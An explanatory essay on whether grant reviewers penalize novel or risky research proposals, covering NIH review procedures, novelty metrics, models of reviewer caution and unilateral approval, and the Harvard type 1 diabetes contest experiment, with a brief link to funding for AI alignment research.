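# Reviewer conservatism and novelty penalties in research funding, and what they imply for AI alignment research

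## How research proposals are judged and what counts as novel

Reviewer conservatism is expert reviewers' tendency to prefer safe or conventional research more than their funder's goals justify. Many scientists believe it is widespread and that highly novel proposals suffer most. Researchers who test this belief usually look for a novelty penalty, which is a lower score or a lower chance of funding for the more novel of two proposals that are alike in every other measured way. The answer matters for much of science because large public funders rely on experts to rank their applications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, evaluates about 80,000 applications a year, as Franzoni and Veugelers report in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2025).

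The same question comes up in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The field is young, and its researchers disagree about which approaches could work. Some funders issue a request for proposals (a public call for the research they want) and have a group judge the submissions, while others let one grantmaker decide alone. Whether a line of work that most of the field finds odd gets funded may therefore depend on who judges it.

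### From submission to decision

Suppose a biologist applies to NIH for funding to treat a thyroid disease with a technique from materials science. Staff send the proposal to a panel of reviewers, whose scores NIH combines into one result. At least three members read the proposal closely. Each writes a critique and enters a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

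NIH reviewers consider innovation alongside significance, the investigator, the approach and the research environment. Since January 2025, NIH has grouped these five criteria into three factors: importance; rigor and feasibility; and expertise and resources. Reviewers don't use a formula to combine these into the overall score. NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, an applicant guide from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, gives the example of an exceptional score for important research that is not innovative.

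The preliminary scores largely determine whether the panel discusses a proposal. Panels normally discuss about half of the applications, but NIH has cut the share to 30–35% in most meetings because it received a record number. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the cut in place for the January 2027 funding round. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without a discussion. NIH may therefore decide on our biologist's proposal without any reviewer having argued for it at a meeting.

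If the panel discusses the proposal, the assigned reviewers may revise their scores. Then every member votes privately, including those not assigned the proposal, who can see the assigned reviewers' scores. Staff average the votes, round to one decimal place and multiply by ten. If ten of twenty members vote 1 (exceptional) and the other ten vote 5, the proposal scores 30. A proposal that gets a 3 from all twenty also scores 30.

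In the last step, the funder decides which proposals to fund. A funding line is the score or rank below which a funder normally rejects proposals. About half of NIH's institutes used to set one, called a "payline", and occasionally funded proposals below it or rejected proposals above it (NIH, 2025). In the same announcement, NIH said that institutes would stop relying on paylines from January 2026. Staff now weigh the reviews against priorities and budgets, and the institute's director decides. In August 2026 NIH also proposed to give applicants and its own program staff only a broad category instead of the final score. Most of the published evidence on novelty at NIH predates these changes.

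Other funders arrange the steps differently. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, reviewers first score proposals independently, and a panel then meets to recommend winners. Because the steps are separate, researchers can check whether a novelty penalty appears in the individual scores or only after the meeting.

In a single-grantor decision, one person could approve the biologist's proposal without anyone else's agreement. This person may ask colleagues for advice, but no scores are averaged and no vote is taken. Any of the ten panel members who voted 1 would probably have funded the project, and any of the ten who voted 5 would probably have turned it down. The biologist no longer needs broad support, but the outcome now depends heavily on who reads the proposal.

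In 1988, the physicist Francis Halzen and his colleagues wanted to use the ice at the South Pole to detect neutrinos, nearly massless particles from space. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave them $50,000 to study how clear the ice was, through a type of small exploratory grant that needed no external review. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) report in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that the team knew so little that its estimate of how deep it would have to drill was off by about 1,000 meters. The project grew into the IceCube observatory, which in 2018 reported a neutrino from a source far outside the solar system. This success is weak evidence for the value of such grants, because people rarely write about the ones that came to nothing.

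### Novelty, risk, interdisciplinarity and unorthodoxy

Complaints about conservative reviewers tend to treat novelty and intellectual distance as one thing. Novelty is how far a proposal's ideas, or the way it combines them, depart from the existing literature. The new element can be a discovery without precedent, such as the virus behind COVID-19, or a new combination of familiar parts. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of the computer mouse, which combined a trackball with electronics. Intellectual distance is how little a reviewer's expertise overlaps with the content of a proposal. A thyroid specialist, for example, may be far from a routine proposal in materials science.

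Scientific risk is uncertainty about how a project will turn out. Franzoni and Stephan break it into parts that a reviewer could estimate separately. For each possible result, let *p* be the probability that the method works, *q* the probability that the result then turns up, and *u* its value to science and society. The expected value is

$$V = u \times p \times q,$$

and a project's useful by-products add terms of their own. A result worth 100 with a 5% chance of success and a result worth 10 with a 50% chance both come to 5. A reviewer who may enter only one number for "impact" has no way to record that the first project could be a breakthrough and the second could not.

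A project can be novel and fairly safe. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, nobody had sequenced the 3 billion base pairs of human DNA, but the available techniques were good enough to guarantee eventual success. The doubt was about time and cost. Determining protein structures was the opposite. It was long a well-established kind of research, but a team either got the structure or got nothing it could publish. The NIH institute that funded this work was cautious because of that risk, which had little to do with novelty. Its informal rule was "no crystal, no grant," meaning that applicants had to show they had already completed the most uncertain step, crystallizing the protein.

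Interdisciplinary research draws on more than one field, and much of it is routine. Physicians and statisticians have run clinical trials together for generations.

A line of research is unorthodox if most researchers and funders in the field do not share its assumptions or methods. In 1995, the immunologist James Allison saw that blocking a molecule called CTLA-4 might free the immune system to attack cancer. Over the next decade, other immune therapies disappointed or did serious harm, clinicians grew skeptical of the whole approach, and drug companies lost interest. Allison kept going with a small biotech company. US regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. His work was still unorthodox and risky in the later years of that effort, even though the idea was no longer new and people usually consider continuing one's own line of work the cautious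 choice.

### Ways of measuring novelty and risk

Researchers who study funding need to measure novelty, but they have no agreed metric. Zhao and Zhang reviewed 37 publications on the subject and concluded that peer review is the only method generally accepted across disciplines. This is a problem for studies of funding because peer review is itself suspected of penalizing novelty.

The most direct way to measure a proposal's novelty is to count new pairs of subject keywords. Professional indexers tag biomedical papers with terms from a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, hired a librarian to tag 150 grant proposals in the same way, then computed what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never occurred together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. A proposal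 with *N* keywords has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 12 keywords has 66, and if 11 are new, the share is one sixth. The great advantage of this measure is that it can be computed before the research is done. But a pair may be new because it is pointless, and the measure misses a radical theory about two terms that often occur together. Fields without a fixed vocabulary have to use the keywords that authors pick, which *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) criticizes as unstandardized and noisy.

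For published papers the classic method looks at unusual combinations of cited journals. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced it in 2013. They take every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compare how often the pair occurs in the literature (*f*) with how often it would occur if someone shuffled the citations at random:

$$z = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over many shuffles. A low *z* marks an odd pairing, and the paper's novelty depends on the low end of its *z* values, at the tenth percentile. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan proposed a rival version in 2017 that counts only first-ever pairs, with more weight for journals that have little in common; 89% of the papers they examined had no such pair.

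Bornmann and colleagues, in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019), compared both versions with the judgments of experts who had tagged biomedical papers as containing, for example, a new finding or a new hypothesis. The Uzzi-type score mostly agreed with the experts, but the first-ever-pair score mostly did not. Zhao and Zhang cite another test in which the Uzzi score overlapped with interdisciplinarity, so a "novelty" penalty on this measure could partly be a penalty for crossing fields. Several studies of funders also apply such scores to applicants' earlier papers rather than to the proposals themselves, and a scientist whose past work is novel can still submit a conventional proposal.

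Novelty can also be measured by the age of the ideas in a text, meaning the number of years since its keywords or concepts first appeared in the literature. This measure identifies work near the research frontier, but it also counts merely fashionable work as novel and misses surprising combinations of old ideas.

The disruption index measures what happens to earlier citations after a paper appears. In the notation of *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026), *Nᵢ* later papers cite the paper but none of its references, *Nⱼ* cite both, and *Nₖ* cite only the references. The usual index is

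$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}.$$

A disruption score near 1 means that later authors stopped citing the work that came before the paper. Proposals can't be scored this way because the calculation requires years of citations. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, distinguish novelty, which is fixed when a work is produced, from impact, which depends on how others receive it. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that a paper automatically gets the maximum disruption score if its references are missing from the database. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) shows that scores drift downward as reference lists get longer, regardless of changes in innovation. Disruption also had a correlation of −0.04 with one standardized measure of novelty in *Triadic Novelty* (2025), so a finding about disruption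 is not a finding about novelty.

Some researchers instead measure how far a scientist's new topic is from that scientist's past work. Someone who moves into a crowded field scores high on this measure but may add nothing new to the field. Reviewers may also be reacting to the person rather than the idea. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for switching fields among applicants to doctoral programs, who have little expertise or reputation to lose. It also found suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field removes about three quarters of the penalty. This pattern looks more like doubt about applicants' fit or training than dislike of new ideas.

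The newest measures use text similarity. A language model turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for documents on similar subjects. A document's novelty is then one minus its average similarity to a set of earlier documents, so the score depends on which set is used. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) compares education proposals with those that the same NSF division had already funded, so an idea that is common in journals but new to the division would score as novel. Comparisons over time can also mislead. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the distance to a paper's nearest neighbors can shrink just because the literature has grown.

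Risk is harder to measure than novelty, and most studies infer it from something else. One sign is a wide spread of outcomes, with more big successes and more failures. Another is the frequency of words that express uncertainty. In a survey cited by Franzoni and Stephan, authors were instead asked directly whether their paper belonged to a high-risk, high-reward area, and about 8% strongly agreed. Papers that authors rated as riskier had more variable citation counts. But all such work on publications has a serious limitation for studying risk, because it leaves out projects that failed so badly that nobody published them.

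### The problem of unobserved quality

If a study measures novelty well and finds that novel proposals get lower scores, it has found a novelty penalty. The penalty doesn't show whether the reviewers made a mistake, because nobody can see how good the proposals really were.

A little algebra shows the difficulty. On a scale where higher is better, let a proposal's score *S* be its true quality *Q*, plus a bias *b* for each unit of novelty *N*, plus random error. Let true quality itself change by *c* for each unit of novelty. Then

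$$S = Q + bN + \text{error}, \qquad Q = a + cN + \text{other causes},$$

and putting the second equation into the first gives

$$S = a + (b + c)N + \text{noise}.$$

The data determine only the sum *b* + *c*. If scores fall by one point per unit of novelty, reviewers may be marking down equally good proposals by one point, accurately scoring proposals that are one point worse, or marking down by two points proposals that are one point better. For the same reason, a study that finds no penalty has not shown that reviewers are fair.

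Researchers can partly separate a penalty for novelty from a difference in merit by holding other things constant. Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals at a medical school received lower scores, after adjusting for the applicants' publications and citations, the subject, and the proposal's length and layout. They also assigned reviewers at random, which provides strong evidence on how a reviewer's expertise affects scores. But researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to existing proposals, and Boudreau and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that the novel proposals had less merit.

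Later results can only partly show whether reviewers were too conservative. According to earlier work that Boudreau and colleagues cite, applicants give up the line of research for one third to one half of rejected proposals, so many of the disputed projects have no results to examine. The judgment also depends on the funder's aim. If a funder wants a few breakthroughs and can tolerate many failures, reviewers may be too conservative even if they correctly predict each proposal's average result and rank by it.

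## Why reviewers might score novel proposals lower

### Discounting an unclear proposal

Reviewers can give a novel proposal a lower score without disliking novelty. Suppose a reviewer knows from experience that the quality of proposals averages 5 on a ten-point scale, with a variance of 4. She reads one that strikes her as an 8. Her impressions are imperfect, so she should move only part of the way from 5 to 8. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, her best estimate is

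$$\text{estimate} = 5 + \frac{4}{4+n}\,(8-5),$$

where *n* is the variance of the noise in her impression. For a conventional proposal that she can judge well, *n* might be 1, and the estimate is 7.4. For a novel one *n* might be 4, and the same impression gives 6.5. With a funding line of 7, only the conventional proposal gets the money, although she has applied the same rule to both.

The rule also raises low impressions. An impression of 2 becomes 2.6 for the conventional proposal and 3.5 for the novel one, so novel proposals lose nothing on average, but they score lower near the top, where funders make their choices. At a funding line of 7, this reviewer would fund about 13% of conventional proposals and 8% of novel ones, even if the two groups were equally good. If discounting is the whole explanation, weak novel proposals should score better than equally weak conventional ones. A penalty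 across the whole range would need an additional explanation, such as a belief, possibly correct, that novel proposals are worse on average.

Boudreau and colleagues set out several rival explanations before testing them at the medical school. They expect noise to show up as wider disagreement among reviewers, which is right if reviewers report their raw impressions. But if reviewers discount their impressions, much of that disagreement disappears from their scores. In the example, the novel proposal has four times the noise variance of the conventional one, but its final scores have only about 1.6 times the variance. If the novel proposal's noise variance were 16, reviewers would disagree equally about both proposals. A study that finds no extra disagreement about novel work is therefore weak evidence against discounting.

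### Unknown odds and stretched expertise

People also dislike odds they cannot estimate, a tendency decision theorists call ambiguity aversion. Most would rather draw a marble from an urn they know is half red and half black than from an urn that one expert says is all red and another says is all black. Franzoni and Stephan apply this to two proposals that a reviewer thinks each have a 20% chance of success. The first uses a method that has worked in about 20% of past attempts, while the reviewer's estimate for the second is a guess. The two can have the same expected value and spread of outcomes, yet most people would prefer the first.

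Risk aversion, by contrast, is a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same expected value. A risk-averse reviewer would mark down both 20% proposals in favor of a safe one, even when the work is familiar, such as determining protein structures. An ambiguity-averse reviewer would mark down the unfamiliar one in particular, so ambiguity aversion would better explain a true novelty penalty. But a reviewer also faces unknown odds when a proposal comes from a field she barely knows, so ambiguity aversion should lead her to mark that proposal down too, and Boudreau and colleagues found the reverse.

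Some researchers think novel proposals score lower because of how experts think. Experts learn patterns that let them judge familiar cases quickly and well. Outside the area where they learned those patterns, their judgment can be worse than a simple statistical formula. A reviewer may then see a novel proposal as a faulty version of something she knows.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012, *NIH Peer Review*). The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They all opposed the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence in the genome. NIH awarded the grant but urged him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it and had strong evidence within four years. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We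 are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. The original reviewers may have relied too much on what they knew about other cells, but they may also have sensibly judged the project unlikely to succeed, since Capecchi himself called it a big gamble.

If reviewers score novel proposals lower because they rely on old mental models, reviewers with similar training should make similar mistakes. They would agree on a low score, and adding more of them would not correct it. The penalty should also be largest for the most novel proposals, since a small departure still fits what reviewers know. But experts notice flaws in familiar work that outsiders miss, so scores should rise with the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's own work, even though they fall with novelty.

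### Self-interest and blame

Reviewers have careers in the fields they judge. A reviewer may favor proposals close to her own work because more attention to the topic brings her money and renown, or she may mark them down because the applicant is a rival. Since these motives push scores in opposite directions, it is hard to predict how self-interest affects average scores. Boudreau and colleagues instead look for an extra penalty on proposals that are both novel and close to the reviewer's own research, since these most threaten her position.

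Funders can also create such incentives by accident. NSF tried a system in which applicants had to review one another's proposals and could earn a bonus for the quality of their reviews. Drawing on several earlier critiques of the design, *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) points out that it gives reviewers a reason not to support a high-risk proposal if they think the group will disagree. A reviewer might therefore give a low score to a proposal they privately admire.

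Fear of blame has a similar effect. When a funded project fails, there is a record of the failure, but there is usually no record that a rejected proposal would have succeeded. Panelists may also worry that a program with modest results will lose future support. Franzoni and Veugelers suggest that this leads them to concentrate on what can go wrong and to favor proposals with strong preliminary findings. Suppose a funded failure hurts a reviewer's reputation as much as a funded success helps it. Backing a project then improves her reputation on average only if the project is more likely than not to succeed. To protect her reputation, she would reject a project with a 5% chance of curing a disease, regardless of how many people had it.

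Fear of blame should therefore lead reviewers to penalize scientific risk, and to penalize novelty only to the extent that novel projects fail more often. This effect should be weaker when nobody can trace a vote to a reviewer, or when the funder announces in advance that it expects most projects to fail. In a 2021 version of their paper, Franzoni and Stephan described panels as insuring against an "empty basket", meaning research that finds nothing. They thought panels might do this for fear of wasting scarce money, but left the question open.

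Part of this caution may come from confusing a cost with a loss. Failed research rarely does direct harm; it usually leaves the field where it was. Franzoni and Stephan compare the money spent to the price of a lottery ticket. But people tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, so a reviewer who sees an unproductive grant as a loss will be more cautious than one who sees it as the cost of trying.

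Applicants adapt to reviewers' demand for proof by doing the uncertain part of the work before they apply. According to Azoulay and colleagues, it is not unusual for an NIH applicant to have already completed but not published two of a proposal's three aims. Established laboratories can pay for this work out of an earlier grant. Newcomers usually can't, so the demand for proof may exclude them as well as novel ideas.

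### One score for value and probability

The scoring form can disadvantage risky projects even if reviewers have no such motives. The previous section described two projects of equal expected value, one with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 and the other with a 50% chance of a result worth 10. The NIH form has no question about these probabilities. Franzoni and Stephan argue that a reviewer who thinks a breakthrough is unlikely may therefore ignore its value. In *Funding risky research* (2023), Franzoni also expects a single impact score to underrate the high-risk, high-gain project in a pair.

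A single score makes a penalty for risk hard to detect, though it doesn't force reviewers to apply one. A low score can mean that a project is probably impossible, or that it is certain to work but not very important. The Good Science Project complains that reviewers constantly make implicit predictions about success but don't have to state them as probabilities. Without stated probabilities, a funder can't later check whether its reviewers were too pessimistic.

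A scale with a maximum adds another problem. Suppose a reviewer gives the modest result a 3 out of 10 for value and thinks the breakthrough is worth ten times as much. The most she can give the breakthrough is 10. If she then multiplies each score by the probability of success, 50% for the safer project and 5% for the riskier one, the results are 1.5 and 0.5. The safer project scores three times as high, although by her own estimates the two have the same expected value.

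Franzoni and Stephan propose that each reviewer name the main outcome and any likely by-product, then give each one a value from 0 to 100 and a probability. Staff would then compute the project's expected value from these numbers. By-products can matter a great deal. The IceCube team, for example, at first placed its instruments too shallow in the ice, then realized it had built the world's most sensitive supernova detector.

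Staff could also calculate how widely a project's possible results vary. A program for bold research could ignore that spread and rank by expected value, while a regular program could favor projects with more certain results. Franzoni and Stephan think this would take reviewers about as much effort as the NIH form, though only a trial could confirm it. Reviewers also need some basis for their probabilities. When Halzen proposed a telescope in the polar ice, any estimate of its chance of success would have been mostly a guess. For such cases, Franzoni and Stephan suggest ranking proposals by potential value alone and first paying for a test of whether the project's method works.

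### Judging research before and after the work

Lower scores could also come from the timing of the review rather than from prejudice. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, assume that a study is valuable when it changes what scientists believe. Its expected value is then the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability times the value of the change in belief it would cause. Journal reviewers already know the result, but grant reviewers have to use their own beliefs to guess how likely each result is.

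Suppose a decisive experiment could show whether an unorthodox theory is true. The researcher who wants to run it gives the theory a 90% chance, and all her peers give it 20%. Gross and Bergstrom use a standard scoring rule from forecasting, in which a forecaster's error is the squared distance between her stated probability and the truth (1 if the theory is true, 0 if it is false). If the theory turns out to be true, the experiment removes an error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 from each peer's belief. If it turns out to be false, it removes only 0.2² = 0.04. The two sides therefore expect very different benefits:

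$$\text{researcher: } 0.9 \times 0.64 + 0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.58$$

$$\text{peers: } 0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.16$$

The researcher could instead work on a question on which her peers think the odds are even. She and the grant reviewers would both value a decisive experiment on it at 0.25. She would rather test her theory, because she expects to surprise everyone and publish well, but the reviewers would rather fund the other experiment. Each side ranks the projects correctly by its own beliefs, and we could tell which ranking was better only by learning whether the theory is true. Gross and Bergstrom therefore use their model to describe what peer review encourages, without judging whether that is good for science.

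Reviewing research after it is done also has limits. If a researcher's peers were almost certain that a theory was false, they would dismiss a positive result as a fluke unless the experiment was decisive. An ambitious researcher therefore looks for questions on which her peers are confident and wrong but can still be persuaded.

Gross and Bergstrom also consider a divided field. Imagine that 70% of researchers feel sure that Mars has no life, 30% feel equally sure that it does, and an experiment could settle the matter. Count 1 for everyone who has to change their mind and 0 for everyone else. A researcher who believes in Martian life expects the result to be worth 0.7, and one who doesn't expects 0.3. Grant reviewers drawn from the same field, if they care about what the field will learn, put it on average at

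$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42.$$

Having to ask for funding first therefore lowers the project's value from 0.7 to 0.42 for someone in the minority, but raises it from 0.3 to 0.42 for someone in the majority. This puts unorthodox researchers in particular at a disadvantage, but a novel idea on which nobody has a strong opinion could do well.

If the reviewers care only about what they themselves will learn, the value drops to zero, since each already feels sure of the answer. Gross and Bergstrom say that, in their experience, funders rarely tell reviewers whether to consider their own learning or the field's. They speculate that reviewers from outside a specialty are more likely to think only of their own learning, because they don't know who in the field disagrees with whom. A panel meeting could help by revealing the disagreement.

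The model also implies that researchers learn not to submit ideas their peers think unlikely, so a study of submitted proposals would miss part of the effect. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private program for quick COVID-19 research. In it, 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others considered unlikely if they had steady funding they could use as they liked. This is only what they said they would do, but it fits the idea that some caution begins before any reviewer reads a proposal.

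### Averaging and independent approval

Averaging reviewers' scores can count against a proposal even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10, and the funder supports any proposal that averages at least 6.8. Proposal A gets 7 from everyone. Proposal B gets 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4. A averages 7 and B averages 6.4, so the funder supports only A.

Suppose instead that one grantmaker decides, using the same bar, and that her opinion is equally likely to match any of the five. She funds A for certain and B with probability 0.4. Adding grantmakers helps a controversial proposal like B only if they sometimes disagree with one another. If three grantmakers form their opinions independently and any of them can approve B alone, all three refuse with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so B finds a funder with probability 0.784. If the three always think alike, the probability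 stays at 0.4.

B is at a disadvantage because it divides opinion, and a proposal can do that without being novel. Averaging scores penalizes novelty only if novel proposals divide reviewers more than others do. Research Professional News gives an example from cancer research, where one school thinks that tumors stimulate the growth of blood vessels and another thinks that tumors form their own substitute. If a panel has equal numbers from both schools, which funders usually regard as fair, each side gives the other's proposals low scores and neither gets funding.

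Averaging scores also hides how much reviewers disagreed, and scientists in *Choose Your Moments* counted disagreement in a proposal's favor. Some funders have tried to avoid this problem with golden tickets. A golden ticket lets a single panel member fund a proposal whatever the others think, so either of the two reviewers who liked B could have used one to fund it.

Averaging has the advantage of reducing noise. In the earlier example, a novel proposal strikes one reviewer as an 8, with a noise variance of 4, and the best estimate of its quality is 6.5. If five reviewers form independent impressions that average 8, the noise variance of the average is only 0.8, and the best estimate rises to 7.5. The panel would fund a good novel proposal that a careful reviewer would have rejected on her own.

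This works only if the reviewers report their raw impressions. If each reviewer discounts her own impression first, their scores average 6.5, and the panel rejects a proposal that their combined evidence supports. The panel as a whole has discounted too much, even though each member reasoned correctly. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as one that comes from the same outdated mental model.

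Letting people approve projects alone has the opposite weakness, which is that more bad projects get accepted. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, works out this trade-off between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones for two reviewers. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability *p*, the chance of acceptance is *p*(2 − *p*) when either can approve it and *p*² when both must. Suppose a reviewer approves 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Letting either reviewer approve a project then accepts 84% of the good projects and 51% of the bad ones, while requiring both to approve accepts 36% of the good and 9% of the bad. Their later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), extends the analysis to committees, which face the same trade-off.

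The problem grows with the number of people who can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want to serve the common good and can each launch an initiative without the others' consent. If each member has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* members launches it is

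$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If an initiative has a true value of −1 and people's estimates of it have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one member of a group of five does so 58% of the time. This happens even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic member decides, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Likewise, if B is a bad proposal, the 0.784 above is the probability of a mistake.

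The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of five panelists can block a proposal, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging a good one, the panel will wrongly block a good proposal 58% of the time. A panel that rejects proposals over a single harsh critique has this problem, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides the outcome instead of the most optimistic one.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some degree, for example by holding a majority vote. Members can also keep deciding independently but require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. In one version of the model, where the initiatives are worth zero on average and the errors are as large as the real differences in value, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only on estimates above 0.54, and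 with four, only on estimates above 1. A funder with several independent grantmakers could apply this by asking each to require a higher estimate than she would if she were deciding alone.

They also allow that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. If people are already too deferential for other reasons, the curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. They suspect this defense has weakened in science, which now rewards originality. But a scientist who wins prizes for original work may still be cautious when she reviews someone else's proposal, so we can't tell from these rewards whether grant panels are too conservative.

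### When a funder should want caution

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the right amount of caution depends on the proposals a funder receives. Suppose, as before, that each reviewer approves 60% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, letting either reviewer approve is better than requiring both as long as a good project gains at least 0.875 times what a bad one loses. If only one in ten is good, it must gain almost eight times as much as a bad one loses. A funder that attracts many confused proposals and a few brilliant ones should therefore be strict unless the brilliant ones are worth a great deal.

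Caution also makes sense when a failure could do much more harm than wasting the grant. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the gene drive, a technique for spreading altered genes through a wild population. It might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but a single release could do irreversible damage. A funder has good reason to want broad agreement before it funds such work. That demand is much harder to justify for a laboratory study whose worst likely result is a wasted grant.

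The number of grants a funder makes also affects how much risk it can reasonably take. A funder that makes 20 grants, each with an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. With 60 grants, the chance is 95%. A small foundation that must show results soon may reasonably prefer safer projects, even if riskier ones have the same expected value. A large public agency has less reason to, provided that its projects don't all depend on the same assumption. Franzoni and Veugelers note that panels normally judge proposals one at a time, so they can't balance risks across everything the agency funds.

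## The medical school experiment on novelty and scores

Boudreau and colleagues could test several of these explanations on real proposals because they helped run the competition that produced the proposals. In 2010 Harvard Catalyst, a research center at Harvard Medical School, held a contest for ideas about type 1 diabetes. *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) describes an unusually open call. Harvard's president emailed the whole university, and the organizers advertised in *Nature* and on a website for prize contests. They received 150 usable proposals. About 42% of entrants were new to the field, and only 9% said they knew it intimately.

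Entrants wrote about six pages describing a question or hypothesis worth pursuing, and did not have to show that they could do the work. The organizers also asked diabetes specialists for "their unexplored ideas" (call quoted in Harvard Gazette, 2010). The twelve proposals with the best average scores won $2,500 each and shaped a later call for proposals for $1 million in research grants. The winners included a college senior and a retired dentist.

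The 142 reviewers were Harvard medical faculty who had published 101 papers on average, about ten times as many as the entrants. Roughly a third had published on the disease, a third had not but had co-authored other papers with someone who had, and a third had done neither. Each scored 15 proposals from 1 (lowest) to 10 for likely impact on patients, care or research, which gave 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it, and entrants did not know who judged them. The reviewers did not meet as a panel, so the results are about individual judgment.

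### What the researchers randomized

The researchers randomly split the proposals into ten batches of 15 and randomly assigned each reviewer one batch. About 14 people therefore scored each proposal, and whether a reviewer specialized in diabetes did not affect which proposals they got. At most funders, staff choose reviewers who know the subject, so specialists could give lower scores because they get harder or weaker proposals.

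Reviewers of the same proposal differ in their intellectual distance from it, so researchers can compare a specialist's score with an outsider's while holding the proposal's quality constant. They can't do this for novelty, because a proposal's novelty is the same for all its reviewers. The study is therefore a randomized experiment on distance but only an observational study of novelty.

### Specialists gave lower scores

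Reviewers who had published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points lower on average than those who had not. For a finer measure, Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own papers and ranked all the proposal-reviewer pairs from closest to most distant. Going from the closest pair to the most distant raised the score by 1.10 points. When they also adjusted for how generous each reviewer was in general, the increase was 0.86 points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) of 0.33.

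If reviewers are ranked by distance, the scores of one a quarter of the way up and one three quarters of the way up would differ by about half a point. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, so distance is a moderate influence. The effect grew steadily with distance and went in the same direction for nearly all reviewers.

The researchers also asked how the ranking would have changed if only the closest expert had judged each proposal. The 150 proposals would have moved an average of 31.8 places. This is a large change, since two unrelated rankings of 150 items differ by an average of about 50 places per item. Much of the change comes from replacing an average of 14 scores with one, which would reshuffle the list even if the one reviewer weren't a specialist.

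To check whether specialists judge better, Boudreau and colleagues statistically removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores. Among the stronger proposals, this made the specialists' ranking differ even more from the wider group's. They take this as a sign that specialists see real differences that others miss, but it could also come from a prejudice that specialists share. There are no later results from these projects to show which explanation is right.

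### How large the novelty penalty is

Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by ranking proposals on the share of their keyword pairs that were new. In their main estimate, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, with a standard error of 0.64. This drop is about one standard deviation of the scores and more than twice the effect of distance.

The estimate uses only 689 of the contest's 2,130 scores, or roughly 49 proposals at about 14 scores each. The researchers wanted to adjust for each entrant's publications and citations, the topic, the number of keywords, and features of the text such as its length and references. They had this information only for entrants from Harvard.

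At low levels of novelty, scores rose as proposals became more novel. The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth, which is about ten proposals if novelty was spread among the Harvard proposals as it was in the whole contest. A few weak entries with odd combinations of keywords could therefore have a large effect on the result.

Without any controls, the coefficient is only −0.25, with a standard error of 0.20, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Novel proposals did about as well in this contest as the rest, and they seem to be penalized only when compared with proposals that are similar in other ways. This is still a novelty penalty in the usual sense, but its estimated size depends heavily on whether the researchers chose the right controls.

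The two estimates probably also come from different sets of proposals. In a simple regression, the standard error is roughly the spread of the scores divided by the spread of novelty and the square root of the number of observations. For the full contest and for the Harvard subset, that gives

$$\frac{2.58}{0.29\sqrt{2130}} \approx 0.19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2.58}{0.29\sqrt{689}} \approx 0.34.$$

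The reported 0.20 is consistent with the full set of contest proposals. If it does come from the full set, the change from −0.25 to −2.67 reflects both the added controls and the loss of two thirds of the proposals.

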